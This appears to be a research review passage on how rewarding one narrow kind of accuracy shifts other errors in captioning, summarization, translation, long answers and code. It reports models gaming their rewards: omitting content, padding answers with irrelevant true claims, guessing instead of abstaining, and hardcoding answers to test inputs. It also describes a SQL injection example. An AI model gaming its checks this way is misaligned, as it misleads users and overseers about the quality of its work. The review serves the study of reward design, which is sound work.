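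In the last row of the table, relation errors reached their highest level, 1.40 per caption, even though the relation penalty was active. Kim and colleagues found that without the whole-image reward, the model wrote very little to avoid penalties, and its captions' similarity to human-written ones fell by half. Because the captions were shorter, it is less likely that relation errors rose simply because the model made more statements.

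A better explanation is that the relation penalty covers too few relations. It applies only when a caption contains one of 20 position words, such as "left", "behind" or "under". The list omits words such as "near" and "beside", and interactions such as holding or riding. Kim and colleagues suggest that the whole-image reward had been discouraging errors about interactions, which the relation penalty misses. Many relation errors therefore went unpenalized even in a run that nominally penalized relations.

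In GPT-4V evaluations, the full reward reduced object, attribute and relation errors in InstructBLIP, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2. The FaithScore results were mostly similar. For InstructBLIP, the share of descriptive sentence parts with an error fell from 19% to 15% for objects, 10% to 8% for attributes and 17% to 12% for relations. LLaVA also improved in all three categories, while mPLUG-Owl2 hardly changed and did very slightly worse on objects.

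These scores divide the number of faulty parts by all descriptive parts, including those that make no claim of the relevant kind, so they don't measure how often claims of that kind are wrong. Kim and colleagues report the scores only for the full reward, which penalizes all three categories. The only evidence that relation errors rose without a relation penalty is therefore GPT-4V's counts.

Some of the full method's improvement may also come from omission. Kim and colleagues write that the method improved coverage, their name for recall, but their figures show coverage falling from 0.45 to 0.42 for LLaVA and from 0.36 to 0.34 for InstructBLIP, and staying at 0.44 for mPLUG-Owl2. These declines are small compared with the drop in InstructBLIP's recall when CHAIR was the only reward.

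### Three reward models and one combined score

In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) ran a similar experiment but found errors differently. They had ChatGPT divide LLaVA's answers into small facts about objects, attributes and relations, and used a newer version of LLaVA to check each fact against the picture. They used these labels to train three reward models, one for each kind of error, to score every part of a sentence. They then trained LLaVA with all three reward models and with each one removed in turn.

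When the model was trained with all three reward models, 3.9% of the objects it named were absent from the picture. Without the object reward model, the figure was 4.7%, close to the 4.8% without any reinforcement learning. On POPE, a separate test of yes/no questions about whether objects are present, the model scored 83.4 after the full training, 81.5 without the object reward model and 81.0 without reinforcement learning. Both measures suggest that penalizing only attribute and relation errors left most object errors uncorrected, which agrees with the ESREAL result.

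The experiment is less informative about attributes and relations because Jing and Du report a single FaithScore for each reduced version, covering all kinds of facts. The score was 89.1% without reinforcement learning, 91.2% with all three reward models, and 90.3% with either the attribute or the relation model removed. Overall accuracy therefore improved even when one category had no penalty, so any decline in that category was smaller than the improvement in the others.

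Such a score could easily hide a small amount of displacement. Suppose 1,000 facts include 50 object errors, 20 attribute errors and 40 relation errors. If training removes 25 object errors but adds 12 relation errors, combined accuracy rises from 89.0% to 90.3%, even though relation errors have increased by almost a third. Jing and Du's results don't show that this happened, but they don't rule it out.

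On another test, the fully trained model improved on questions about objects, attributes and relations. But its training penalized errors in all three, as in the full ESREAL run.

### When training on objects helps elsewhere

Training against object errors can also improve a model's answers about other things. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* introduces SENTINEL, a method that builds its training data from the model's own sentences. At each point in a description, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and two object detectors check the image for the objects they name. A sentence becomes a preferred example if both detectors find all of its objects, and a rejected one if it names an object that neither detector finds. The method ignores objects that only one detector finds.

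The researchers used about 8,600 of these pairs to train the smaller version of LLaVA-v1.5 with a form of direct preference optimization. On one test of detailed descriptions, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. They then tested the model on AMBER's yes/no questions and compared it with other methods, including EFUF, which trains the same model to make text about absent objects less likely and text about real objects more likely.

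| AMBER question | Untrained score | SENTINEL | EFUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 82.4 | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| State, such as colour | 57.7 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Number | 69.9 | 74.8 | 65.1 |
| Action | 81.1 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Relation | 67.7 | 70.6 | 67.4 |

SENTINEL improved every score. The gains outside object errors are spillover, because its training data distinguished sentences only by whether their objects were real. The larger version of LLaVA-v1.5 also improved in every category, by 7.4 points on number and 6.6 on relations, but by less than a point on state and action. The paper's count of six improvements includes AMBER's overall attribute score, which combines state, number and action, so there are four separate off-target categories.

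The size of the spillover is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues' F1 scores combine precision, the share of the model's "no" answers that are right, with recall, the share of questions whose correct answer is "no" that the model answers correctly. They found that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers "yes" in 24.5% of cases and wrongly answers "no" in only 3.5%. Its F1 scores would therefore tend to rise if it became more willing to say "no", even if it understood the pictures no better. Training a model not to mention absent objects could plausibly have that effect.

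Plain accuracy, which also covers the "yes" questions, rose from 71.5% to 76.1% over all of AMBER's questions. About 35% of those questions concern existence, and the F1 scores imply that the model's accuracy on them rose from 70% to 80%, which accounts for most of the overall improvement. Accuracy on the attribute and relation questions together must then have risen from about 72% to 74%. By this rough estimate, the spillover is modest, and a greater tendency to answer "no" may still explain part of it.

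The paper also found that one mistake in a description makes later ones more likely. Replacing a description's second sentence when it contained an invented object made invented objects less likely in later sentences. In captions, fewer invented objects would also mean fewer false attributes assigned to them. But an answer to a yes/no question has no earlier sentences to influence it, so the AMBER improvements must come from a change in how the model responds to pictures or to questions.

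EFUF, by contrast, lowered scores in the off-target categories. It raised the existence score by 2.9 points but lowered the number score by 4.8 and the state score by 2.2. The declines for action and relation were under one point and could be noise. The fall in the number score is good evidence of displacement, because a method that targets invented objects made the model worse at counting real ones.

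EFUF and SENTINEL started from the same model and targeted the same category of error, so the choice of target alone doesn't determine how other errors change. The methods differ in both their data and their training objectives, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. The results fit Shang and colleagues' analysis of shared features, in which the same penalty can raise or lower another error depending on what the two outputs have in common.

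A third method in the comparison, HA-DPO, shows that the overall attribute score can hide a decline in one type of attribute. HA-DPO trains the model to prefer responses that GPT-4 has corrected, so it doesn't target objects alone. The overall score rose from 64.0 to 66.1 and the number score rose by 8.6 points, but the state score fell from 57.7 to 56.5.

All of these category scores are for LLaVA-v1.5, a model from 2023. The SENTINEL paper also trained newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, which invented objects in 15% of its descriptions before training and 4.7% afterwards. Newer models may gain less from such a penalty because they have fewer object errors to remove, but any harm to their counting would matter just as much.

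### Questions and descriptions can disagree

Answering questions about a picture is a different task from describing it. AMBER scores free descriptions only for objects, because Wang and colleagues could not rely on models to mention attributes and relations unprompted. A model that stops mentioning colours will make no colour errors in its captions, but it may still answer questions about colour incorrectly. A model may also answer a simple question about how many dogs there are correctly and still add wrong numbers to a long description.

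Models' results on image descriptions and on yes/no questions sometimes move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues compared two training stages of a model called MiniGPT-v2. In its descriptions, the later stage named 31.6% of the real objects, up from 22.1%, and invented slightly fewer objects. But its score on the yes/no questions fell from 16.6 to 10.8. They also found that the larger of two LLaVA-1.5 models invented fewer objects but scored lower on the questions. The larger version of MiniGPT-4 invented more objects and scored higher on the questions.

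The SENTINEL comparison contains a bigger discrepancy between image descriptions and question answering. RLAIF-V, which trains a model on feedback about the individual claims in its responses, reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 52.7% to 7.8%. But the model's accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of difficult questions about images, fell from 46.9% to 35.4%.

The ESREAL and SENTINEL results don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues counted relation errors in captions the model wrote freely, while the SENTINEL researchers tested relations with AMBER's yes/no questions. They also defined relations differently, since AMBER's relation questions cover only whether two objects touch. After SENTINEL training, a model might make more relation errors in its captions even though it answers AMBER's questions better. Testing that would require counting and checking the attribute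 and relation statements in its captions.

### References to scans that the model never saw

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) targeted a much narrower kind of error. Models that describe chest X-rays often refer to earlier scans they have not seen, because the radiologists' reports in their training data compare new scans with earlier ones. A model given only one image might write that a shadow on the lung has grown. The researchers trained a model against these references and checked whether its reports remained accurate in other respects.

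The researchers collected about 20,000 real reports that probably contained comparisons with earlier scans and had GPT-4 write a version of each without them. For example, GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", and it deleted lines that made no sense without the earlier scan. The researchers then trained the model to favour the edited report over the original. However, GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans.

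Most lines in a rejected report are correct, but ordinary direct preference optimization gives them the same weight as the faulty ones. Banerjee and colleagues worried that this would penalize good statements along with bad ones, so they also tried giving the lines unrelated to the errors half the normal weight, or none.

The trained models wrote 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines that referred to earlier scans, and kept their clinical accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues measured accuracy with automatic scores on 1,383 cases. A radiologist or a trainee also checked the models' reports for 33 cases for discrepancies likely to affect a patient's care, without knowing which model wrote each report.

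The model referred to missing scans far less often and overall accuracy held up, so this looks like residual error, with other mistakes staying at about the same level. But the accuracy measures combine many kinds of findings, so one kind could have become worse while another improved. The editing itself could also displace errors. A report that says the heart is "unchanged" doesn't say whether it is enlarged. Without that phrase, the model must either leave the heart out or make a direct claim about its size, which might be wrong.

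The way they selected the final models also favoured good accuracy results. They saved a version every 2,000 training steps and ranked the versions on a separate set of cases, both by how often each referred to earlier scans and by clinical accuracy. They put the version with the best average rank through the final test, so a version that stopped referring to earlier scans but lost much of its accuracy was unlikely to be chosen.

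## What happens to summaries and long answers when a factuality score is the reward?

A program can check the objects in a caption against a list, but no list can cover all the ways a summary can go wrong. Developers therefore use a factuality score, an automatic estimate of how well a text agrees with its source document or with known facts. Each factuality metric detects some kinds of false statement much better than others, and the kinds it misses are off-target.

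The main training experiments on summaries date from 2020 to 2023. Their error rates don't apply to current models, but the experiments are still the most detailed evidence on how factuality rewards affect summaries.

### Seven kinds of error in a summary

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sort factual errors into seven types and illustrate them with a short text about vaccines. In the text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, and finally run successful trials. Scientists do not expect a COVID-19 vaccine this year, although trials have started. The examples below are lightly adapted from the paper.

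| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine. They expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year. |
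| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects statements | Scientists ran human trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA. |
| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Annotators applied these labels to 2,250 machine-written summaries from two news collections. CNN/DM summaries are about three sentences long and copy much of their wording from the article, while XSum summaries condense a BBC article into one sentence. The annotators found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The most common types were entity and coreference errors in CNN/DM, and out-of-article and entity errors in XSum.

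### What the metrics miss

Pagnoni and colleagues then measured how closely several metrics agreed with the annotators, and repeated the calculation leaving out one group of errors at a time. If agreement drops when a group is left out, the metric was good at detecting that group.

FactCC, a classifier trained on sentences with artificial mistakes, was the best at detecting predicate, entity and circumstance errors, but it barely helped detect errors in coreference and discourse links. DAE, which checks each grammatical relation between words, did best on those. Two metrics that generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the article failed to detect them at all. With FactCC as the reward, a model would therefore lose little reward by joining two true statements with a false "because".

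In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine sets of human annotations into a benchmark called AggreFact. They distinguished intrinsic errors, which misstate something in the source, from extrinsic errors, which add something that isn't in it. For summaries with only one type of error, they calculated how many each metric flagged. Here are the results for four of the metrics on errors in noun phrases, such as names, places and objects.

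| Metric | CNN/DM, misstated | CNN/DM, added | XSum, misstated | XSum, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (questions and answers) | 63% | 72% | 33% | 41% |
| QAFactEval (questions and answers) | 56% | 79% | 67% | 55% |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 66% | 82% | 50% | 49% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 56% | 63% | 83% | 74% |

On CNN/DM, all four metrics detected added content better than misstated content, but on XSum three of them did the opposite. A developer therefore can't assume that a metric's weaknesses on one kind of document will be the same on another. ChatGPT's high figures for XSum also need some caution, because a metric that flagged every summary would score 100%. When Tang and colleagues also counted false alarms, ChatGPT's accuracy on XSum was between 60% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

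About nine tenths of these single-error summaries came from older models. On CNN/DM, the metrics were about ten points less accurate on summaries by the benchmark's newest models than on those by its oldest, whose mistakes were more obvious. The mix of errors may have changed too. Roughly half of the errors in AggreFact's CNN/DM summaries and 70% of those in its XSum summaries were extrinsic. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports 95% for more recent models' summaries of whole books. Books and news articles are hard to compare, but a reward that misses added content would miss nearly all of the errors in those book summaries.

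Even people disagree about which type an error belongs to. Two of the projects in AggreFact annotated the same XSum summaries and found very different mixes of error types. An apparent shift between types could therefore come from a change of annotators.

### Choosing translations by a score

Translation offers a simple way to see how a metric's blind spot affects the output. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had a model translate sentences between German and English, producing 100 candidates for each. Instead of training the model on a metric, they used the metric to compare every candidate with the others and kept the one most similar to the rest on average.

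Amrhein and Sennrich compared translations selected by COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, with those selected by BLEU and chrF++, which count overlapping words and characters. In one example, a musician left a band in 1970, but the translation that COMET selected gave the year as 1980. After checking all the apparent number errors by hand, they found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, but 7.2% and 16.6% with two versions of COMET. The version with more number errors also did worst on people's names in both directions of translation.

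All the metrics chose from the same kind of candidates, so the difference comes from the metric. The comparison doesn't show whether COMET made number errors more common than in a randomly chosen candidate or only removed fewer of them than BLEU did. Amrhein and Sennrich note that COMET sometimes selected a wrong number even when most candidates had the right one, which suggests an increase in at least some cases.

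In an earlier test with deliberately swapped numbers, COMET usually scored the correct translation higher. But the candidates in that test were otherwise good, whereas real candidates differ in many ways. If a metric subtracts only a little for a wrong year, a smoother phrase elsewhere can outweigh the error. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial examples of wrong numbers and names. The selected translations improved, but they still matched the source's numbers less often than ordinary translations did.

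### A reward made of questions

Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, trained a summarizer with a reward based on multiple-choice questions. They generated the questions from a human-written summary of the same article. If that summary said that the Federal Reserve had increased interest rates, a question might delete "Federal Reserve" and "interest rates" and offer four pairs of phrases to fill the gaps, including the correct pair in reverse order. A separate model answered the questions using only the machine-written summary, and the reward was the average probability it gave to the correct options.

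This reward penalizes summaries that omit or misstate who did what to whom. It does not penalize an invented detail unless that detail leads the model answering the questions to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues combined the question score with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the human-written one.

Three judges then read summaries of 100 *New York Times* articles and marked three types of error. A hallucination error was content that didn't appear in the article. An out-of-context error was a fact without the context it needed. The third type was a subject, object or clause that the summary wrongly deleted or replaced.

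| Summaries with this error | Hallucination | Out of context | Deletion or substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ROUGE only | 9% | 26% | 22% |
| Trained with ROUGE and questions, plus a graph of the article | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| Written by people | 21% | 10% | 10% |

The errors that the questions penalize fell by more than half, while invented content became two and a half times as common, which is consistent with displacement. But the reward may not have caused the rise, because Huang and colleagues gave only the system trained with questions a graph of the people, things and events in each article. Judges also rated that system's summaries as more informative, and a summary with more statements has more opportunities for error.

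Another finding does suggest that the reward played a part. Summaries with hallucination errors tended to get slightly higher scores from both the questions and ROUGE, whereas summaries with the other two types of error got lower ones. Under the covariance formula, this positive correlation with the reward means that training should increase hallucination errors. But the correlation was weak, and Huang and colleagues calculated it across different articles, while the formula requires it to hold among possible summaries of the same article.

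The correlation is likely due to the human summaries, more than a fifth of which contained information that wasn't in the article. Often the writer had added background knowledge, such as "Massachusetts" where the article said "Boston". A reward for matching these summaries can favour a model that adds such details too.

### Rewarding summaries that follow from the article

A reward can avoid this problem by comparing the summary with the article instead of with a human summary. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), an entailment classifier estimates the probability that a summary follows from its article, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original summarizer.

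The experiments mainly used XSum, where the original summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles and often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues started from such a model, with 11 billion parameters, and trained it with either a strong or a weak KL penalty. They also sampled summaries more randomly in the weak-penalty run. Human raters then answered yes/no questions about summaries of 100 articles.

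| | Before this training | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters find it supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters find it covers what matters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words taken from the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

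The share of supported summaries doubled with the weak penalty. Summaries became 18% shorter, but raters found that they covered the important points more often, so most of what was lost was probably unimportant. But in one experiment, a much smaller model with 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of the originals, much like the captioning model that earned high rewards by naming almost nothing.

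Roit and colleagues also looked at how summaries changed during training in 60 cases where the classifier's verdict switched. The most common route to a better score was omission. In 27 cases the model dropped a detail, such as the offence for which the police had arrested two people. In 13 it replaced a specific statement with a broader one, so that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida, and in 16 it changed the main claim.

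Errors remained in 39 of the 100 summaries from the model with the weak penalty. Of these, 28 contained small additions, mostly names, numbers, places and job titles. The classifier accepted most of these additions, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it was relying on background knowledge instead of the article. For example, one summary called a man the Irish ambassador when the article mentioned only his name. He had in fact been an ambassador, which may be why the classifier accepted the summary.

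They did not sort the original model's errors in the same way, so the number of small additions before and after training can't be compared. The table does allow a rough test for errors that the classifier misses. Before this training, the classifier accepted about 64% of summaries, but raters found only 27% supported, so at least 37% of all summaries were unsupported but accepted. With the weak penalty, the same subtraction gives at least 38%, and the figure can't exceed 43%, because raters found the other 57% supported.

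If training had only moved probability from rejected summaries to accepted ones, without changing the mix among accepted summaries, undetected errors would have risen to at least 54%. The actual figure was much lower, so the model improved in ways that the classifier couldn't directly reward. Dropping details explains part of this, since deleting a detail removes any error in it, including one the classifier would have missed. With the strong penalty, the minimum for undetected errors is 44%, up from 37%. This could indicate some displacement, but it could also be chance, because each of the raters' figures has a margin of error of about five points.

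### Is it only copying?

A summarizer can also avoid errors by copying phrases from the article. The summary is then accurate, but the model may be no better at putting things in its own words. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) examines how much of the progress in accuracy came from copying alone.

Ladhak and colleagues sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a headline-writing task, into four groups by the share of each summary's words that came from the article. They trained a separate model on each group, without any method for improving accuracy. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the article, and annotators judged 72% of its headlines faithful. For the model that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%. They drew a curve through the four results. A method for reducing errors is a real improvement only if its result lies above this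 curve, meaning it is more accurate than a model that copies equally often.

Two published methods failed this test on Gigaword. A normal model was faithful 83.3% of the time. Training only on words that DAE labeled correct raised this to 86.3%, and discarding examples that were very hard for the model to predict raised it to 87.2%. But both methods also increased copying. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives 87.5% and 87.8% at the same levels of copying, so neither method did better than copying alone. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, the method based on DAE was more faithful than the control models at the same level of copying.

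Summaries can become more faithful without more copying, though. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to choose, from four candidate headlines, the least copied one that still seemed faithful. The headlines it chose were faithful 84.2% of the time, slightly more often than the normal model's, and 65% of their words came from the article, compared with 76% for the normal model.

Copying may also explain the gain from the entailment reward, since the share of words from the article rose from 69% to 75%. The model didn't copy long passages, as its copied stretches averaged about one word both before and after training. Roit and colleagues' ratings also include an earlier method called CLIFF, which took 73.4% of its words from the article, slightly more than the model trained with the strong KL penalty. Yet raters found only 28.3% of CLIFF's summaries supported, compared with 39.0% of that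 model's. CLIFF uses a smaller model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that copying accounts for only part of the gain.

### Work from 2026

No summarization study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted errors by type both before and after training on a narrow factuality reward. The closest recent evidence comes from related tasks.

*EAGER* (2026) studies event extraction, in which a model finds events in a text and fills in their roles, such as the attacker, target and place of an attack. The paper compares a basic reward with several versions that have added terms, and counts each kind of error. With every one of these versions, the model produced 2,086 to 3,917 fewer extra entries than with the basic reward, confused roles less often, and invented 152 to 196 fewer statements. The model also missed 430 to 2,422 more entries.

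Total errors still fell by as many as 8,315, so the tradeoff was favourable if all errors matter equally. Omissions increased, but invented statements became rarer along with the other false entries, so there is no sign that one kind of false statement replaced another. The added reward terms probably caused both changes, because the comparison run had the same basic reward.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) trained a model to answer financial questions in agreement with retrieved documents. Of the errors that remained after training, 55% were dates or periods that the documents gave but the model left out, 28% were wrong times, and 17% were wrong numbers, mostly from imprecise rounding. These are shares of the remaining errors, so they don't show whether training made the model leave out more dates.

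### Long answers that are true but beside the point

When a model answers an open question from memory, there is no source document to check against. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program called VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and has a language model decide whether the search results support it. If F of an answer's T claims are supported, their factuality reward is

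F / (T + 1).

The reward could include two terms besides the factuality score. A detail term, λ · log(1 + F), increases with the number of supported claims, F. A relevance term adds a fixed bonus, μ, if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on its own most accurate answers. They then trained it with GRPO on different combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

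| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
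| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on factuality alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30, so the model didn't improve by saying less, as the captioning model trained only on CHAIR did. The "+ 1" in the reward discourages answers with a single claim, which can score at most 0.5. Training didn't lead to short answers, even though an answer with just five correct claims would have scored 0.83, more than the roughly 0.73 that the trained model's typical answer scored.

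The answers became less relevant. In one early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made this worse. It raised both the number and the proportion of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

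Such padding can make a model appear more accurate than it is. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims about a person and 10 of them are supported. If the model adds 20 safe claims about immigration law, the proportion of supported claims rises from 50% to 75%, although the answer is no more accurate about the person. Padding isn't the whole explanation here, because unsupported claims also fell from 22.1 to 10.1. But without separate figures for relevant claims, we can't tell how much more accurate the model became on what people asked.

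GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned model from which the GRPO training started to be about as good as the original, preferring 51.0% of its answers. Rewarding factuality alone lowered this to 43.5%, while rewarding relevance as well raised it to 54.4% and reduced the proportion of supported claims by only 1.6 points. The contrast between the runs is good evidence that rewarding factuality alone caused the decline, though the table gives only one result for each reward. GPT-4o judged the answers as a whole, so these percentages don't show how many irrelevant statements the answers contained.

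Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization. To keep the model from shortening its answers, they paired more accurate answers with less accurate ones of nearly the same length. This worked in that the trained model gave slightly more supported claims than the original. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so keeping the answers from getting shorter did not protect their quality.

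Factual errors may also increase when developers reward something else. Chen and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length, mainly on mathematics and code, with similar models that weren't. Of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 44.7% were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that the reasoning training neglected factual accuracy. But these are finished products that differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

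### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

For a short question with one right answer, a model that doesn't know can guess or decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that common grading methods favour guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than declining.

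Accuracy-only grading scores a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as equally bad, so training on it can turn admissions of ignorance into false statements without any loss of reward. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates how much such a score can fail to show, using two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
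|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers, partly because it attempts more questions. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong. The models differ in more than how often they guess, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of training on accuracy alone.

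Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model the value of t in the question. The penalty is one point when t is 0.5 and nine points when t is 0.9. As with the statements in a caption, answering raises the expected score only if p, the probability of being correct, is above a threshold, which here is t. A higher penalty therefore leads to fewer wrong answers but more abstentions, including some on questions that the model would have answered correctly.

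Stating the threshold matters because the right balance between answering and abstaining depends on the use. A model trained with one hidden penalty will abstain too often for some uses and guess too often for others, but a model that is given the threshold can adjust. Few benchmarks state one. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which grades a software fix only by whether it passes a set of tests.

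## What happens to code when only passing tests is rewarded?

In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Masud, Wasi and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and found that developers who train models to write code mostly base the reward on running the program and checking what it does, usually with unit tests. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Programs can also be insecure, slow or hard to maintain, and a reward based on ordinary unit tests mostly doesn't target those errors.

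### What a test can detect

| Kind of error | Example | Do ordinary tests detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not run | A syntax error or a crash | Yes |
| Wrong output | Using "and" where the task said "or" | Yes, on the inputs they try |
| Insecure | A visitor can alter a database query | Only if a test attacks the program |
| Hard to maintain | Missing type information, unreachable lines | No |
| Slow | Repeating work that one pass could do | Only beyond the time limit |

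Tests catch the most common ways that programs fail outright. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) ran three code models on programming-contest problems and sorted the failures by type. About 60% of the failing programs printed the wrong output and 25% printed nothing. Another 8% ran out of time, and the rest crashed or ran out of memory.

Incorrect code can pass a small set of tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that models' pass rates fell by up to 29% when researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. A model can also write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

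Security flaws are harder to catch because an insecure program can behave perfectly for ordinary users. Here is a Python function that looks up a customer's orders in a database:

```python
def order_totals(cur, customer):
    cur.execute("SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

A test that asks for Ana's orders gets the right answer. But the function pastes whatever the user types straight into the query. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as their name, the database receives this:

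```sql
SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is always true, so the function returns everyone's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual fix is a parameterized query, which sends the name separately so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

```python
    cur.execute("SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (customer,))
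```

Both versions pass the test with Ana and receive the same reward. A test with a customer called O'Brien would happen to expose the unsafe version, because the apostrophe ends the text early and causes an error. A developer could also add a test that attempts an injection, but it would cover only the attacks the developer thought of.

### Training with tests, with an analyzer, or with both

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on this question. Its method, REAL, combines unit tests with a static analyzer, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. To detect SQL injection, the analyzer traces whether user input can reach the database without passing through a safeguard.

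The two rewards are

r_quality = 1 if the analyzer finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise,

r_function = (tests passed) / (all tests),

and REAL combines them as

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. A program that doesn't run receives −1 instead.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using PPO, on three datasets:

- SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks. Each asks for a program that queries a database, and the only flaw that counts is SQL injection.
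- SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks, and its analyzer looks for 17 kinds of security weakness.
- APPS+ has 2,038 training tasks and 519 test tasks, all algorithmic problems. Its analyzer, MyPy, checks maintainability instead of security, for example whether a function states what type of value it returns.

Yao and colleagues also trained each model with only the tests as the reward, and separately with only the analyzer, keeping the rest of the training the same. The tests-only runs penalize functional errors but not security or maintainability errors. Since the tests are the whole reward, these runs can be compared with the untrained model.

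When the 7B model was rewarded only for passing tests, the share of its SafeSQL programs that were functional rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share that were secure fell from 88.2% to 5.9%.

### How many working programs are secure?

The overall security figure includes programs that don't work. A broken program may be secure only because it does so little, so the figure could fall simply because more programs work. A fairer comparison looks only at the functional programs:

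secure share of functional programs = (share both functional and secure) / (share functional).

For the 7B model on SafeSQL, this share fell from 91% (58.8 / 64.7) before training to 4% (3.5 / 87.1) afterwards. Yao and colleagues don't report this share, but their results allow the same calculation for every model and dataset. In the table below, "clean" means the analyzer found no flaw, and each cell gives the figures before and after training that rewarded only passing tests.

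| Dataset and model | Functional | Clean share of functional programs | Number both functional and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41.2% → 77.6% | 49% → 3% | 17 → 2 |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45% → 7% | 23 → 5 |
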